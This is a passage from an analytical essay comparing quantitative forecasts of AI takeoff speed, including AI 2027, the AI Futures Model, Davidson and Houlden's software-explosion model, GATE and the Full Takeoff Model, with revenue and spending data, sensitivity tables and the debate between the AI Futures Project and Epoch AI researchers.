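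Revenue has since grown faster. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. That is a growth rate of 7.5 times a year, compared with 4.7 times in 2025 and 3.1 times in 2024. From the August figure, revenue would reach $100 trillion in mid-2031 if it grew 4.1 times a year, and in early 2030 if it grew 7.5 times.

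Neither date is a serious forecast. Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation aggressive, because growth this fast often slows as companies get larger. Anthropic's growth has already slowed. Its revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, to $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, which is faster than the AI Futures Project assumed.

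Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would take revenue growth of four times or more in 2026 as evidence that advanced AI would arrive earlier, and growth of two times or less as evidence that it would arrive later. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic needed only another 14% in revenue to reach four times. Revenue growth is evidence about when takeoff will start and how much money there will be for chips, but it provides little evidence about how long takeoff will last, which in the fastest forecasts depends on the returns to software research.

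### Spending is still far below GATE's optimum

Potlogea and Ho report that GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of that by doing their work. A $25 trillion investment could therefore roughly pay for itself by bringing full automation forward six months.

Actual spending is much lower than in GATE, though it is growing quickly. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, or about 0.7% of world output. GATE's figure for 2025 is 34 times as large, even though the companies' total includes some spending unrelated to AI.

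Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so large. AI companies can't capture all the benefits of their research, but allowing for that barely changes the planner's initial investment. Adding doubt about whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks lowers that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Investors may also expect regulation, high taxes or expensive robots, or GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

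A less extreme prediction has held up better so far. Epoch AI wrote in its announcement of *GATE* that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025, and that much of this investment will come before AI generates much revenue. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in a little over four years. Companies are also committing money well before they have the revenue to cover it. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

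Anthropic plans to raise some of this money by selling shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, with an option for the underwriters to buy another 124 million. On those terms the offering would raise at most about $74 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's spending commitments, so the company will need its revenue to keep growing quickly.

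### Money doesn't immediately buy more chips

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. Some of that money goes toward higher prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's return to an operating loss to compute bought on short notice, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than compute from its multi-year deals. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss.

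This supports GATE's assumption that compute gets more expensive when companies try to expand quickly. It also means spending grows faster than compute. Some companies can't get capacity on time. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald.

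## Why AI 2027's authors revised their takeoff forecast

*AI 2027*'s takeoff calculation assumes a fixed supply of chips and relies on guesses about how long humans would need for each step. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with the AI Futures Model, in which compute grows and the speed of takeoff depends mainly on how quickly AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With Lifland's inputs, the median takeoff is slower than in the old model. Less than a year later, the same forecasters concluded from evidence inside Anthropic that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027 after all.

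### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

The AI Futures Model has three stages. It uses the same equations in all three, but different parts of the equations matter in each stage.

The first stage ends with the automated coder (AC). The December version estimates when this will happen by extending METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, then adjusting for slower growth in compute and staff and for AI's growing help with research. With Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, five years later than in a comparable version of the old timelines model. About two of those years come from expecting AI to help less with research before it can do all the coding. The old timelines model left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the pace of progress forever. The separate takeoff forecast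 already accounted for diminishing returns, so this correction doesn't explain why the forecast takeoff became slower.

The second stage runs from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The new SAR is easier to reach than the one in *AI 2027*, because it has to match the best researcher's taste but doesn't have to be 30 times faster and more numerous. If AI's research taste is already good when coding is automated, this stage can be very short. Otherwise its length depends on how fast taste improves and how much automated coding helps when experiments are still limited by the supply of chips.

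In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Besides the superintelligent AI researcher and ASI, the AI Futures Project tracks the milestone top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The project acknowledges that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. Better coding matters less and less in this stage because compute for experiments limits progress. Some simulations go from SAR to ASI in months, while others stall until compute grows.

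### How the new model measures acceleration

To compare the old and new models, the AI Futures Project uses a ratio, b. It is the time AI takes to double the progress multiplier, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. For *AI 2027*, b follows from r, the returns to software research:

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

The values of r in the old forecast give a b of about 0.7.

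In the new model, b describes a simplified case in which AI has fully automated research, compute and coding stay the same, and only research taste improves. With Lifland's median inputs,

b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

The 0.315 measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software efficiency doubles, the next doubling takes 2^0.315, or 1.24, times as much research effort. The 0.248 measures how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. Doubling software efficiency also makes each experiment 2^0.248, or 1.19, times as valuable, which offsets only part of the 24% increase in required effort.

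At that rate, software has to double about four times before research goes twice as fast. By then, further progress takes 2.4 times as much effort, so even at twice the speed it takes 1.2 times as long, which is the value of b.

The table shows how this difference could affect six doublings of the multiplier, if the first takes a month and b stays constant. Six doublings make research 64 times faster, slightly less than the 80-fold increase that *AI 2027* assumes between the SAR and ASI. Davidson and Houlden measure software by the number of AI workers it could supply, but their median r of 1.2 converts to a b of 0.89.

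| Model | b | Sixth doubling | Time for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, median | 0.7 | 5 days | 2.9 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, median r | 0.89 | 17 days | 4.6 months |
| Steady exponential growth | 1 | 1 month | 6 months |
| AI Futures Model, median, taste only | 1.2 | 2.5 months | 10 months |

Takeoff can take less than a year even if b is above 1, as the last row shows. But the total depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it took four months instead of one, the same six doublings would take more than three years.

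### Why the median became slower

The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change in b, by elimination, to how quickly AI's research taste improves. *AI 2027* had already estimated how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and the new estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find is fairly favourable to fast takeoff.

For b to fall to 0.7 with the 0.315 unchanged, the 0.248 would have to rise to about 0.65. Each doubling of software would then make experiments 57% more valuable, instead of 19%.

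*AI 2027* never directly estimated how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable. Its estimate was implied by guesses about how long progress would take with only humans doing the research. For the new model, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on various measures. This is an improvement because it starts from observed progress, but that progress was in skills other than taste. Lifland told AXRP that the rate at which taste improves is the most important input for a fast intelligence explosion, and that essentially nobody had studied it publicly.

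The uncertainty about b is correspondingly wide. In 38% of the simulations, b is below 1, so research accelerates through better taste alone, which the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity". In 17%, b is below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as the value in *AI 2027*. The model doesn't allow b to fall below 0.5, but this hardly limits the acceleration, because at 0.5 the multiplier would become infinite in twice the time of the first doubling if nothing else slowed it down.

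### What compute growth changes

The forecast for the length of takeoff changed less than b did. The old model's median time from the superhuman coder to ASI was about a year. The new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least that fast. (This is a coincidence, as the other 38% refers to simulations in which b is below 1.)

Takeoff is faster than b suggests because b leaves out coding improvements and new chips. New chips allow more experiments and larger training runs, and larger runs improve research taste even without new ideas. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, that growth alone would make each experiment about a quarter more valuable every year.

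Compute growth matters most in the slowest simulations, because it restarts takeoffs that would stall with a fixed stock of chips. The new model therefore gives very slow takeoffs a lower probability than the old one did. It also gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability, because taste improves more slowly in it. The AI Futures Project describes its investigation of compute growth's effect as shallow, but the explanation fits the way the two models work. The project also thinks takeoffs of under ten years still get too little probability, because the new model leaves out AI speeding up chip design and production.

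Lifland puts the probability of reaching ASI within one year of the automated coder at 30%, and within three years at 60%, compared with the model's 26% and 43%. Apart from hardware, his main reason for the higher figures is that a company with a vast supply of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. He expects that the model's unknown mistakes, on average, make its forecast takeoff too fast, but he thinks the reasons to expect a faster takeoff are stronger.

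In an interview that AXRP published in August 2026, Lifland gave a median of two years from the automated coder to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of about ten years, possibly a little more. The two-year median is consistent with the probabilities he gave in December. He probably made these estimates in early 2026, because his median for the automated coder was still 2032 in the interview, and by April he had moved it to an earlier date.

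Lifland also warned against calculating the length of takeoff by subtracting one median date from another. His median dates for the automated coder and TED-AI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years. TED-AI can arrive late because the automated coder is late or because takeoff is slow, so the long tails of his forecasts for the automated coder's arrival and the length of takeoff both push back TED-AI's median date.

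### Early automation and fast takeoff

In the AI Futures Model, takeoff tends to be faster when it starts earlier. In 35% of the simulations where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, b is lower than *AI 2027*'s median inputs imply, about twice the share among all simulations.

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why an earlier superhuman coder tends to be followed by a faster takeoff in its model. First, some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder, so they bring its arrival forward and also shorten the takeoff. Second, the forecasters assumed that when AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste tends to improve quickly too. That assumption is plausible, since both skills depend on general ability, but it means the forecasters built part of the correlation into the model.

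Kokotajlo says a late takeoff might be faster than an early one, partly because chips would pile up during the long wait. He adds that the first AI to reach the relevant thresholds might use compute very inefficiently, which would leave it more room to improve on the same hardware.

### Changes between February and August 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If the rest of the scenario slowed by the same proportion, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, about a year and a half instead of a year. Later data raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which would put the end of takeoff in late 2028. This method assumes that takeoff will fall behind the scenario by the same proportion as the years before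 it, although different forces drive takeoff.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The update changed the expected start of takeoff more than its expected duration.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) changed how the model calculates takeoff. The earlier version left out the time it takes to retrain a model with improved algorithms. The new version simulates the leading company's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less common. This brings the model closer to Ord's argument that acceleration is limited by how quickly AI can complete each cycle of the feedback loop.

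Lifland also changed two inputs in the opposite direction after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's evaluation of research taste, in which Claude Opus 5 roughly matched human experts on the verifiable tasks. He raised the rate at which AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 in the model's units, and the advantage of the best researchers over the median from 3.7 to 4 times. Halstead, who joined the forecast with this update, chose 2.69 and 4.35. Kokotajlo kept his estimates of 3 and 4.

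These differences are large enough to change whether research accelerates through taste alone. If the December calculation used Lifland's earlier values and nothing else in it changed, his new values lower b from 1.2 to about 1.07, while Halstead's give about 0.92 and Kokotajlo's about 0.89. So three people who built and use the same model would disagree about whether its median case accelerates, mostly because of a rate that researchers have only begun to measure.

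Each forecaster also adjusts the model's takeoff by hand. Kokotajlo and Lifland still make it faster. Halstead caps the time from the automated coder to TED-AI, to account for AI speeding up chip research and production. In each simulation, the cap is equally likely to be two, five or ten years, or absent. He also applies a six-month minimum with 25% probability, to allow for unforeseen delays. The AI Futures Project now makes all these forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out deliberate slowdowns.

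### The November 2026 revision

In November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times faster, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs.

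If software accounts for half of normal progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, AI would have to make software research about 2.4 times faster to make overall progress 1.7 times faster. By comparison, *AI 2027* gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5.

All the forecasters now expect the SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at only 50%. Lifland and colleagues checked the new forecast with several simple extrapolations, most of which put the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software progress accelerates on its own. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also puts superintelligence within a year, using a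 naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds.

The METR estimate is strong evidence against one part of the December revision, the lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it automated all coding. It is much weaker evidence about b, which describes research after humans have stopped contributing. If early automation is correlated with fast takeoff, a larger speed-up today makes a low b more likely, but the forecasters partly assumed that correlation.

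Lifland and colleagues also kept only the simulations that match the new speed-up, and in these the median date for the SAR is February 2027. The median is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because those that match only the November speed-up have usually been accelerating even faster. Fewer than one in 25 simulations had predicted what happened, and filtering leaves the structure of the failed model unchanged, so these extreme runs are a weak basis for a date as precise as February. The forecasters haven't reached firm conclusions about why the model was wrong.

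Other commentators are more sceptical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasts have moved in the right direction, but he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of imminent superintelligence don't match data on AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the tasks that AI can complete in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those it completes at either company. This gap is a serious problem for forecasts that use task length to predict when the automated coder will arrive. But METR estimated how fast AI is improving rather than how long it can work alone, so research at Anthropic could have accelerated as much as METR thinks even if Naam is right.

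## What happens to the forecasts when assumptions are swapped

The AI Futures Project's forecasters use the same model but get takeoffs of different lengths because they choose different inputs. Putting one group's assumption into another group's formula extends the comparison to the older models and shows how much each assumption matters. Each calculation changes one or two inputs, keeps the rest at their medians and leaves out growth in compute, so the resulting durations are illustrations rather than the modellers' forecasts.

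### A multiplier that stops growing

*AI 2027* divides the time humans alone would need by a progress multiplier that rises from 25 at the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 250 at the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 at ASI. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the initial speed-up from full automation is only 8, the low end of the range that one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's methods gave for the SAR. The table shows the effect of keeping the multiplier at 8, and of some milder changes.

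| Change to *AI 2027*'s calculation (illustrative) | SAR to SIAR, years | SIAR to ASI, years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Multiplier jumps at each milestone but doesn't rise in between | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Every multiplier is about a third as high (8, 80 and 640) | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Multiplier stays at 25 | 0.76 | 3.8 |
| Multiplier stays at 8 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Humans need 10 years instead of 5 to get from the automated median researcher to the SAR | 0.94 | 0.94 |

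If the multiplier stays at 8, the last gap takes 74 times as long. A factor of 31 comes from starting the gap at 8 instead of 250, and the remaining factor of 2.4 comes from removing the multiplier's growth within the gap. The original two-month estimate for this gap therefore depends mostly on how much AI has sped up research before the gap begins.

A constant multiplier is an extreme assumption because it means that an SIAR speeds up research no more than the first automated researchers did. Davidson and Houlden don't assume this. In their median case, software progress starts at eight times its recent pace, and AI's advantage over a fixed human staff keeps growing after that.

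The last row uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's own less favourable case, in which humans alone would need 60 years to get from the SAR to the SIAR instead of 19. Their rule for diminishing returns then makes the last gap longer too:

80 × 4^1.5 − 80 = 560 human-only years

At the original multipliers, each gap takes about 11 months. Getting from the SAR to ASI takes almost two years, about four times as long as with the published medians. Keeping the multiplier at 8 has a much larger effect, resulting in 14 years.

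### A different r or initial speed-up

In Davidson and Houlden's model, three years of overall progress is six years of software progress, or 24 doublings at one every three months. If r stays fixed and software has no ceiling, the time they take is

time = (3 months / s) × (1 − q^24) / (1 − q)

where s is the initial speed-up and q = 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) is the length of each doubling compared with the last.

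| Initial speed-up | Illustrative time at r = 0.6 | At r = 1.2 | At r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 23 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 8 times | 5.6 years | 0.52 years | 0.26 years |
| 32 times | 1.4 years | 0.13 years | 0.06 years |

Davidson and Houlden point out that doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole software intelligence explosion happen twice as fast. Doubling r from 1.2 to 2.4 also halves the time, but halving it to 0.6 makes the same progress take 11 times as long. At r = 0.6, an eightfold speed-up saves almost no time, since software would need only six years to advance that far at its recent pace.

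The 0.3 in the formula is p, which sets how much research speeds up when the number of AI researchers doubles. Davidson and Houlden call p less important, which is true near r = 1. With an eightfold speed-up and r at 1.2, raising p from 0.15 to 0.6, their full range, only shortens the time from 7.4 to 4.5 months. With r at 0.6, the time varies from 1.9 to 76 years over the same range of p, because p also sets how quickly progress slows down.

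Like the simulation, these figures change p while holding r fixed. Davidson and Houlden considered the objection that they should instead vary the more basic quantities that determine both. They replied that their best evidence is about r. If extra researchers help more than expected, the difficulty of finding new ideas must also be rising faster than expected, or past progress would have been quicker than it was.

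### Why r can't be copied from one model to another

Davidson and Houlden choose a value for r and put it into their equation, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's r of 4 is implied by two separate guesses about how long humans would take and how much AI would speed up the work. Anyone who wants to set r to 1.2 in *AI 2027* has to decide which guess to change.

*AI 2027* with "an r of 1.2" can be modeled in two ways, which give very different results. One keeps the 19 human-only years from SAR to SIAR but slows the multiplier's growth, so that it rises from 25 to 67 instead of 250. Crossing the gap then takes about six months instead of three and a half. The other keeps the multipliers but makes the research harder for humans. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule, the 19 human-only years become about 520, and crossing the gap takes eight years.

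The two r values are also based on different quantities. Davidson and Houlden count equivalent parallel copies of the AI, while Kokotajlo and Lifland value research labour by how much it speeds up research. With p at 0.3, the number of copies must double 3.3 times to double the speed of research.

This difference cancels out in the calculation of r, so 4 does describe higher returns than 1.2. But the doublings are still different sizes. The eightfold rise in the multiplier between the SIAR and ASI is three doublings on Kokotajlo and Lifland's scale and ten on Davidson and Houlden's. Using 4 in Davidson and Houlden's formula without converting the number of doublings would make takeoff look much too short.

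Even "value of labour" has two meanings. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the SIAR by its skill, leaving out any shortage of chips, but they calculate r from the overall speed of research, which includes that shortage. If the fivefold gain behind their r of 4 were a gain in skill alone, and labour made up half of research input, research would be only 2.2 times faster and r would be about 2.

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) uses a third scale, on which software doubles when training needs half as much compute. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces 1.25 of these doublings. This figure is not directly comparable to the later 1.2, because Davidson and Houlden treat one FTM doubling as worth two doublings of parallel copies. On their scale, 1.25 would become 2.5 before any of their other adjustments.

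The r estimated from computer-vision data depends heavily on how progress is measured, even when the underlying progress is the same. Davidson and Houlden double the r of 1.4 to include gains in ability, but lower it to about 1 if the measure is how many copies of an AI a company can run. They lower it because algorithms that make training four times more efficient make running the AI only two to four times more efficient.

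### Published sensitivity analyses

Davidson tested the FTM by moving each parameter from a conservative value to an aggressive one while keeping the others fixed. He ranks the seven most important for takeoff speed in this order:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task.
2. The effective-compute gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them.
3. The penalty for having many researchers work in parallel.
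4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How much the tasks that AI can't do hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking can replace training.

Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Changing one parameter at a time also hides connections between parameters, such as the one between the training requirement and the gap.

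In Davidson's simple calculation without AI help, halving the gap from four orders of magnitude (OOMs) to two cuts the time needed to cross it by more than half, from eight years to two to three. This is because developers can cross about one OOM quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, which covers half of a two-OOM gap but only a quarter of a four-OOM gap.

The importance of the top-ranked parameter depends on how one defines takeoff. When Davidson lowered the typical training requirement by five orders of magnitude, the median takeoff shortened by 41% if defined by tasks across the economy, but by only 14%, from 4.3 to 3.7 years, if defined by tasks in software and hardware research.

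Epoch AI describes GATE's main settings but doesn't rank them numerically. According to the *GATE* paper, the effective-compute gap is the main influence on the speed of automation. Users can also change the returns to research, the limits on hardware and software efficiency, the cost of rapid expansion, the planner's patience, and how much the tasks still done by humans limit output. The paper lists the training requirement and the cost of expanding compute among the most uncertain inputs. Epoch AI also warns that varying the inputs can't correct for what the model leaves out.

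Potlogea and Ho's run with all three optional restrictions tested economic growth more than the length of takeoff. GATE's solver sometimes misses the best plan, so Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes substantially.

In both the FTM and GATE, the distance AI has to cover matters more than the returns to software research. That makes sense because takeoff in these models ends when AI can do all human work, and until then much of the progress comes from spending and better chips. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts at about the point where takeoff ends in the other two models, and it keeps the chips fixed.

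The penalty for parallel work ranks third in importance in the FTM, but the related parameter p matters little in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, probably because they choose the initial speed-up separately. If p determined the initial speed-up, and the 900-fold increase in labour at full automation consisted entirely of extra researchers, the speed-up would be 900^p, which is 2.8 at the low end of their range for p and 59 at the high end. With r at 1.2, three years of progress would then take 1.8 years at the low end and under three weeks at the high end.

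### Which assumptions have the largest effect

The next table shows how the forecasts change when one assumption at a time is varied across its published range. The forecast for *AI 2027* is the time from SAR to SIAR, and for Davidson and Houlden's model it is the time needed to make three years' worth of AI progress.

| Assumption | Model | Published range | Illustrative result | Longest divided by shortest |
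|---|---|---|---|---|
| r when AI takes over research | Software intelligence explosion model | 0.4 to 3.6 | 2.6 months to 150 years | 700 |
| Human-only time | *AI 2027* | 2.3 to 380 years | 2 weeks to 5.9 years | 165 |
| Multiplier of the SAR, with the SIAR's ten times higher | *AI 2027* | 8 to 139 | 3 weeks to 11 months | 17 |
| Initial speed-up | Software intelligence explosion model | 2 to 32 | 7 weeks to 2.1 years | 16 |
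| p | Software intelligence explosion model | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.5 to 7.4 months | 1.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling | Software intelligence explosion model | 6 to 16 years of progress | 7 to 9 months | 1.3 |

The ranges aren't directly comparable, because the one for human-only time is an 80% interval, the one for the SAR's multiplier is a 90% interval, and Davidson and Houlden's are the hard limits of their simulation. The order of the top two could easily change, but the gap between the top four and the bottom two is too large to be explained by these differences. The ceiling would matter far more over a longer span of AI progress, such as the one to ASI.

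Nearly all of r's effect comes from values below 1. Raising r from 1 to 3.6 only reduces the result from nine months to 2.6 months. For anyone confident that r is at least 1, the initial speed-up therefore matters more than r's exact value. Without that confidence, they can't rule out a takeoff that stalls until more chips arrive.

Some differences between the models come only from definitions. GATE's effective-compute gap is 5.9 OOMs and the FTM's is 4, but GATE measures from the point when AI can do 10% of tasks, while the FTM measures from 20%. Measured from 20%, GATE's gap is 5.2 OOMs, which removes about a third of the difference.

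The speed of software progress has the same problem. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to include improvements made after training, then to three months to count parallel copies. Six years of software progress is 12 doublings at the six-month rate and 24 at the three-month rate. Combining 24 doublings with the six-month rate would give a takeoff of about a year instead of six months, even with no disagreement over Davidson and Houlden's assumptions.

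## The dispute between the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI researchers

The longest-running public argument between the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI researchers is about whether AI will automate AI research well before it automates most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it will, so they expect most of takeoff to happen inside one company. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked at Epoch AI in early 2025, expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs first and to speed up progress mainly by enlarging the economy. This disagreement is harder to express as an adjustable number in a model than most of the assumptions compared so far.

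### Forecasts of 4, 13 and 40 years

In November 2023, Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, Cotra at Open Philanthropy and Erdil at Epoch AI. *AI Timelines* is a three-hour written discussion between them, hosted by Habryka, about when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively.

Much of Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo and Cotra was about how much to trust Cotra's compute-based model. Kokotajlo called it, especially in Davidson's expanded version, the best available guide to both timelines and takeoff. Erdil gave only a 50% chance that Davidson's model would turn out, 30 years later, to have captured most of what mattered. He said he would have more or less agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of it. His median was much later than theirs because he saw no other clear route to such capable AI if scaling up compute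 wasn't enough.

Erdil also distrusted arguments with extraordinary conclusions, and he expected unforeseen problems to cause delays. Kokotajlo agreed that projects tend to overrun but said this was no reason to halve the slope of a steady trend such as Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

All three agreed that they would shorten their forecasts substantially if they saw an AI learn one kind of video game and then pick up another very quickly. Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected this ability to improve much within a few years. Cotra thought companies could get around the limitation by training AI directly on machine-learning engineering. Erdil considered the limitation one of the main reasons that AI wouldn't speed up its own development much.

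### How much research contributes to growth

Erdil and Barnett set out their alternative in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (March 2025). They start from American growth between 1988 and 2022, when labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year. Private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and they estimate that public research contributed about the same amount. Research therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth, while investment in more and better equipment accounts for about half.

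They also think a 1% increase in research raises economic output by about a fifth as much as a 1% increase in labour, which raises it by about 0.6%. At those rates, doubling research would raise output by 9%, compared with 52% for doubling labour. Even if research caused all the growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain, doubling research would raise output by only 23%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in April 2025, in the takeoff forecast they published with *AI 2027*. They find it plausible that most of AI's value will eventually come from uses other than research, but they expect automated research to produce huge gains in capabilities in a short time. This answers the argument as it applies to takeoff speed, because growth statistics show where economic value has come from and provide little evidence about whether one company could get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence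 in a year. But the reply contains no new evidence that a company could move that fast.

Erdil and Barnett's own figures also imply that AI workers, while scarce, could raise output more in research than across all jobs. They say the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Enough AI workers to double the country's research staff would therefore add 5% to the workforce if spread across all jobs, and raise output by about 3%. In research, they could raise output by up to 9%, but only after a delay and with enough equipment.

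Erdil and Barnett point out that a company captures little of the benefit of its research, so it has less reason to use AI for it. The argument is good for most research but weaker for AI research, because a company that improves its own models can use them immediately.

In the comments on *Most AI value will come from broad automation*, Barnett clarified that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating other labour. He wasn't saying that technological progress matters less than other sources of value, or that AI will always fall short of people. His claim could be true even if takeoff were as fast as in *AI 2027*.

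### Whether AI research is an exception

Erdil and Barnett accept that the software feedback loop might make AI research an exception. Earlier work at Epoch AI suggested that this loop was about as likely as not to accelerate if researchers' effort were the only input. They think experiments are an input too, partly because experiment compute and software efficiency have both been growing three- to fourfold a year. With experiments included, they expect r to be near or below 1. They describe their evidence as low-quality but still conclude that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely by default.

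Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments matter, but they expect r to stay well above 1, and they refer readers to Davidson for the details. This is their least supported reply, because it rests mainly on their own guesses about r.

Erdil and Barnett wrote, as one of their supporting observations, that software libraries and AI tools had already automated much of the programming in research, with only marginal benefits. This observation is now out of date. A commenter on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, an outside reply to their essay, objected that AI had only recently become good at coding and that few organisations had adapted to it.

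By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding twice as fast, and he considered a speedup of 1.04 times roughly the lower bound. Lifland and colleagues used his median in one of their forecasts. The doubled pace of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic in November is far from an explosion but more than a marginal benefit.

### Which work AI takes over first

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research requires much more than reasoning. They judged that AI could do only six of the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists by abstract reasoning alone. Just one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The tasks that required more than reasoning included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They then asked GPT-4.5 to classify the tasks in 12 research occupations and concluded that much of the work requires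 physical presence or advanced computer use.

They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over a large share of routine work. People would see several waves of job losses before AI caused explosive growth or rapid medical progress, and public opinion would change well before takeoff. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI research speeds up dramatically while most of the economy still looks familiar.

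Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research requires broad abilities that would transfer to other fields. They still expect companies to automate it early, because companies have a strong incentive to do so and easy access to data, and because the work depends on cognitive skills. They add that coding has been one of the jobs most susceptible to automation so far.

This reply is much better than the one about r. Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers because their work includes physical tasks, such as preparing tissue samples, that AI research doesn't require. Erdil and Barnett's argument still applies to long projects and to coordination with other people. AI research involves both, as do many office jobs. But an AI company can train its models to do these things in AI research first, much as Cotra suggested in 2023.

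*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* adds several reasons to expect early automation:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could pay even if the first AI workers are expensive to run.
- Science depends on the best ideas more than on avoiding mistakes, so an AI with flashes of brilliance could be useful there long before anyone would trust it with surgery.
- Few rules require a human to do AI research, unlike work in many other fields.

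The same reply argues that countries might automate AI, chip design and military research first because these add the most to national power, even if broader automation would add more to growth. It also notes that Erdil and Barnett don't discuss the chip technology loop. Their view is closest to the slower loop, which runs through chip production and the wider economy.

### Whether the framework decides the result

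After *AI 2027* appeared, critics in the comment threads complained that its framework determined the result before anyone chose the parameters. They thought testing basic assumptions, such as whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, would be more useful than refining the input ranges.

The clearest example came from the separate timelines model. A reader, Peter Johnson, found that its forecast for the superhuman coder hardly depended on how long a task AI could already do. In 40 to 45% of the simulations, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then all the later ones, however many there are, bring the total to only

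T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T months

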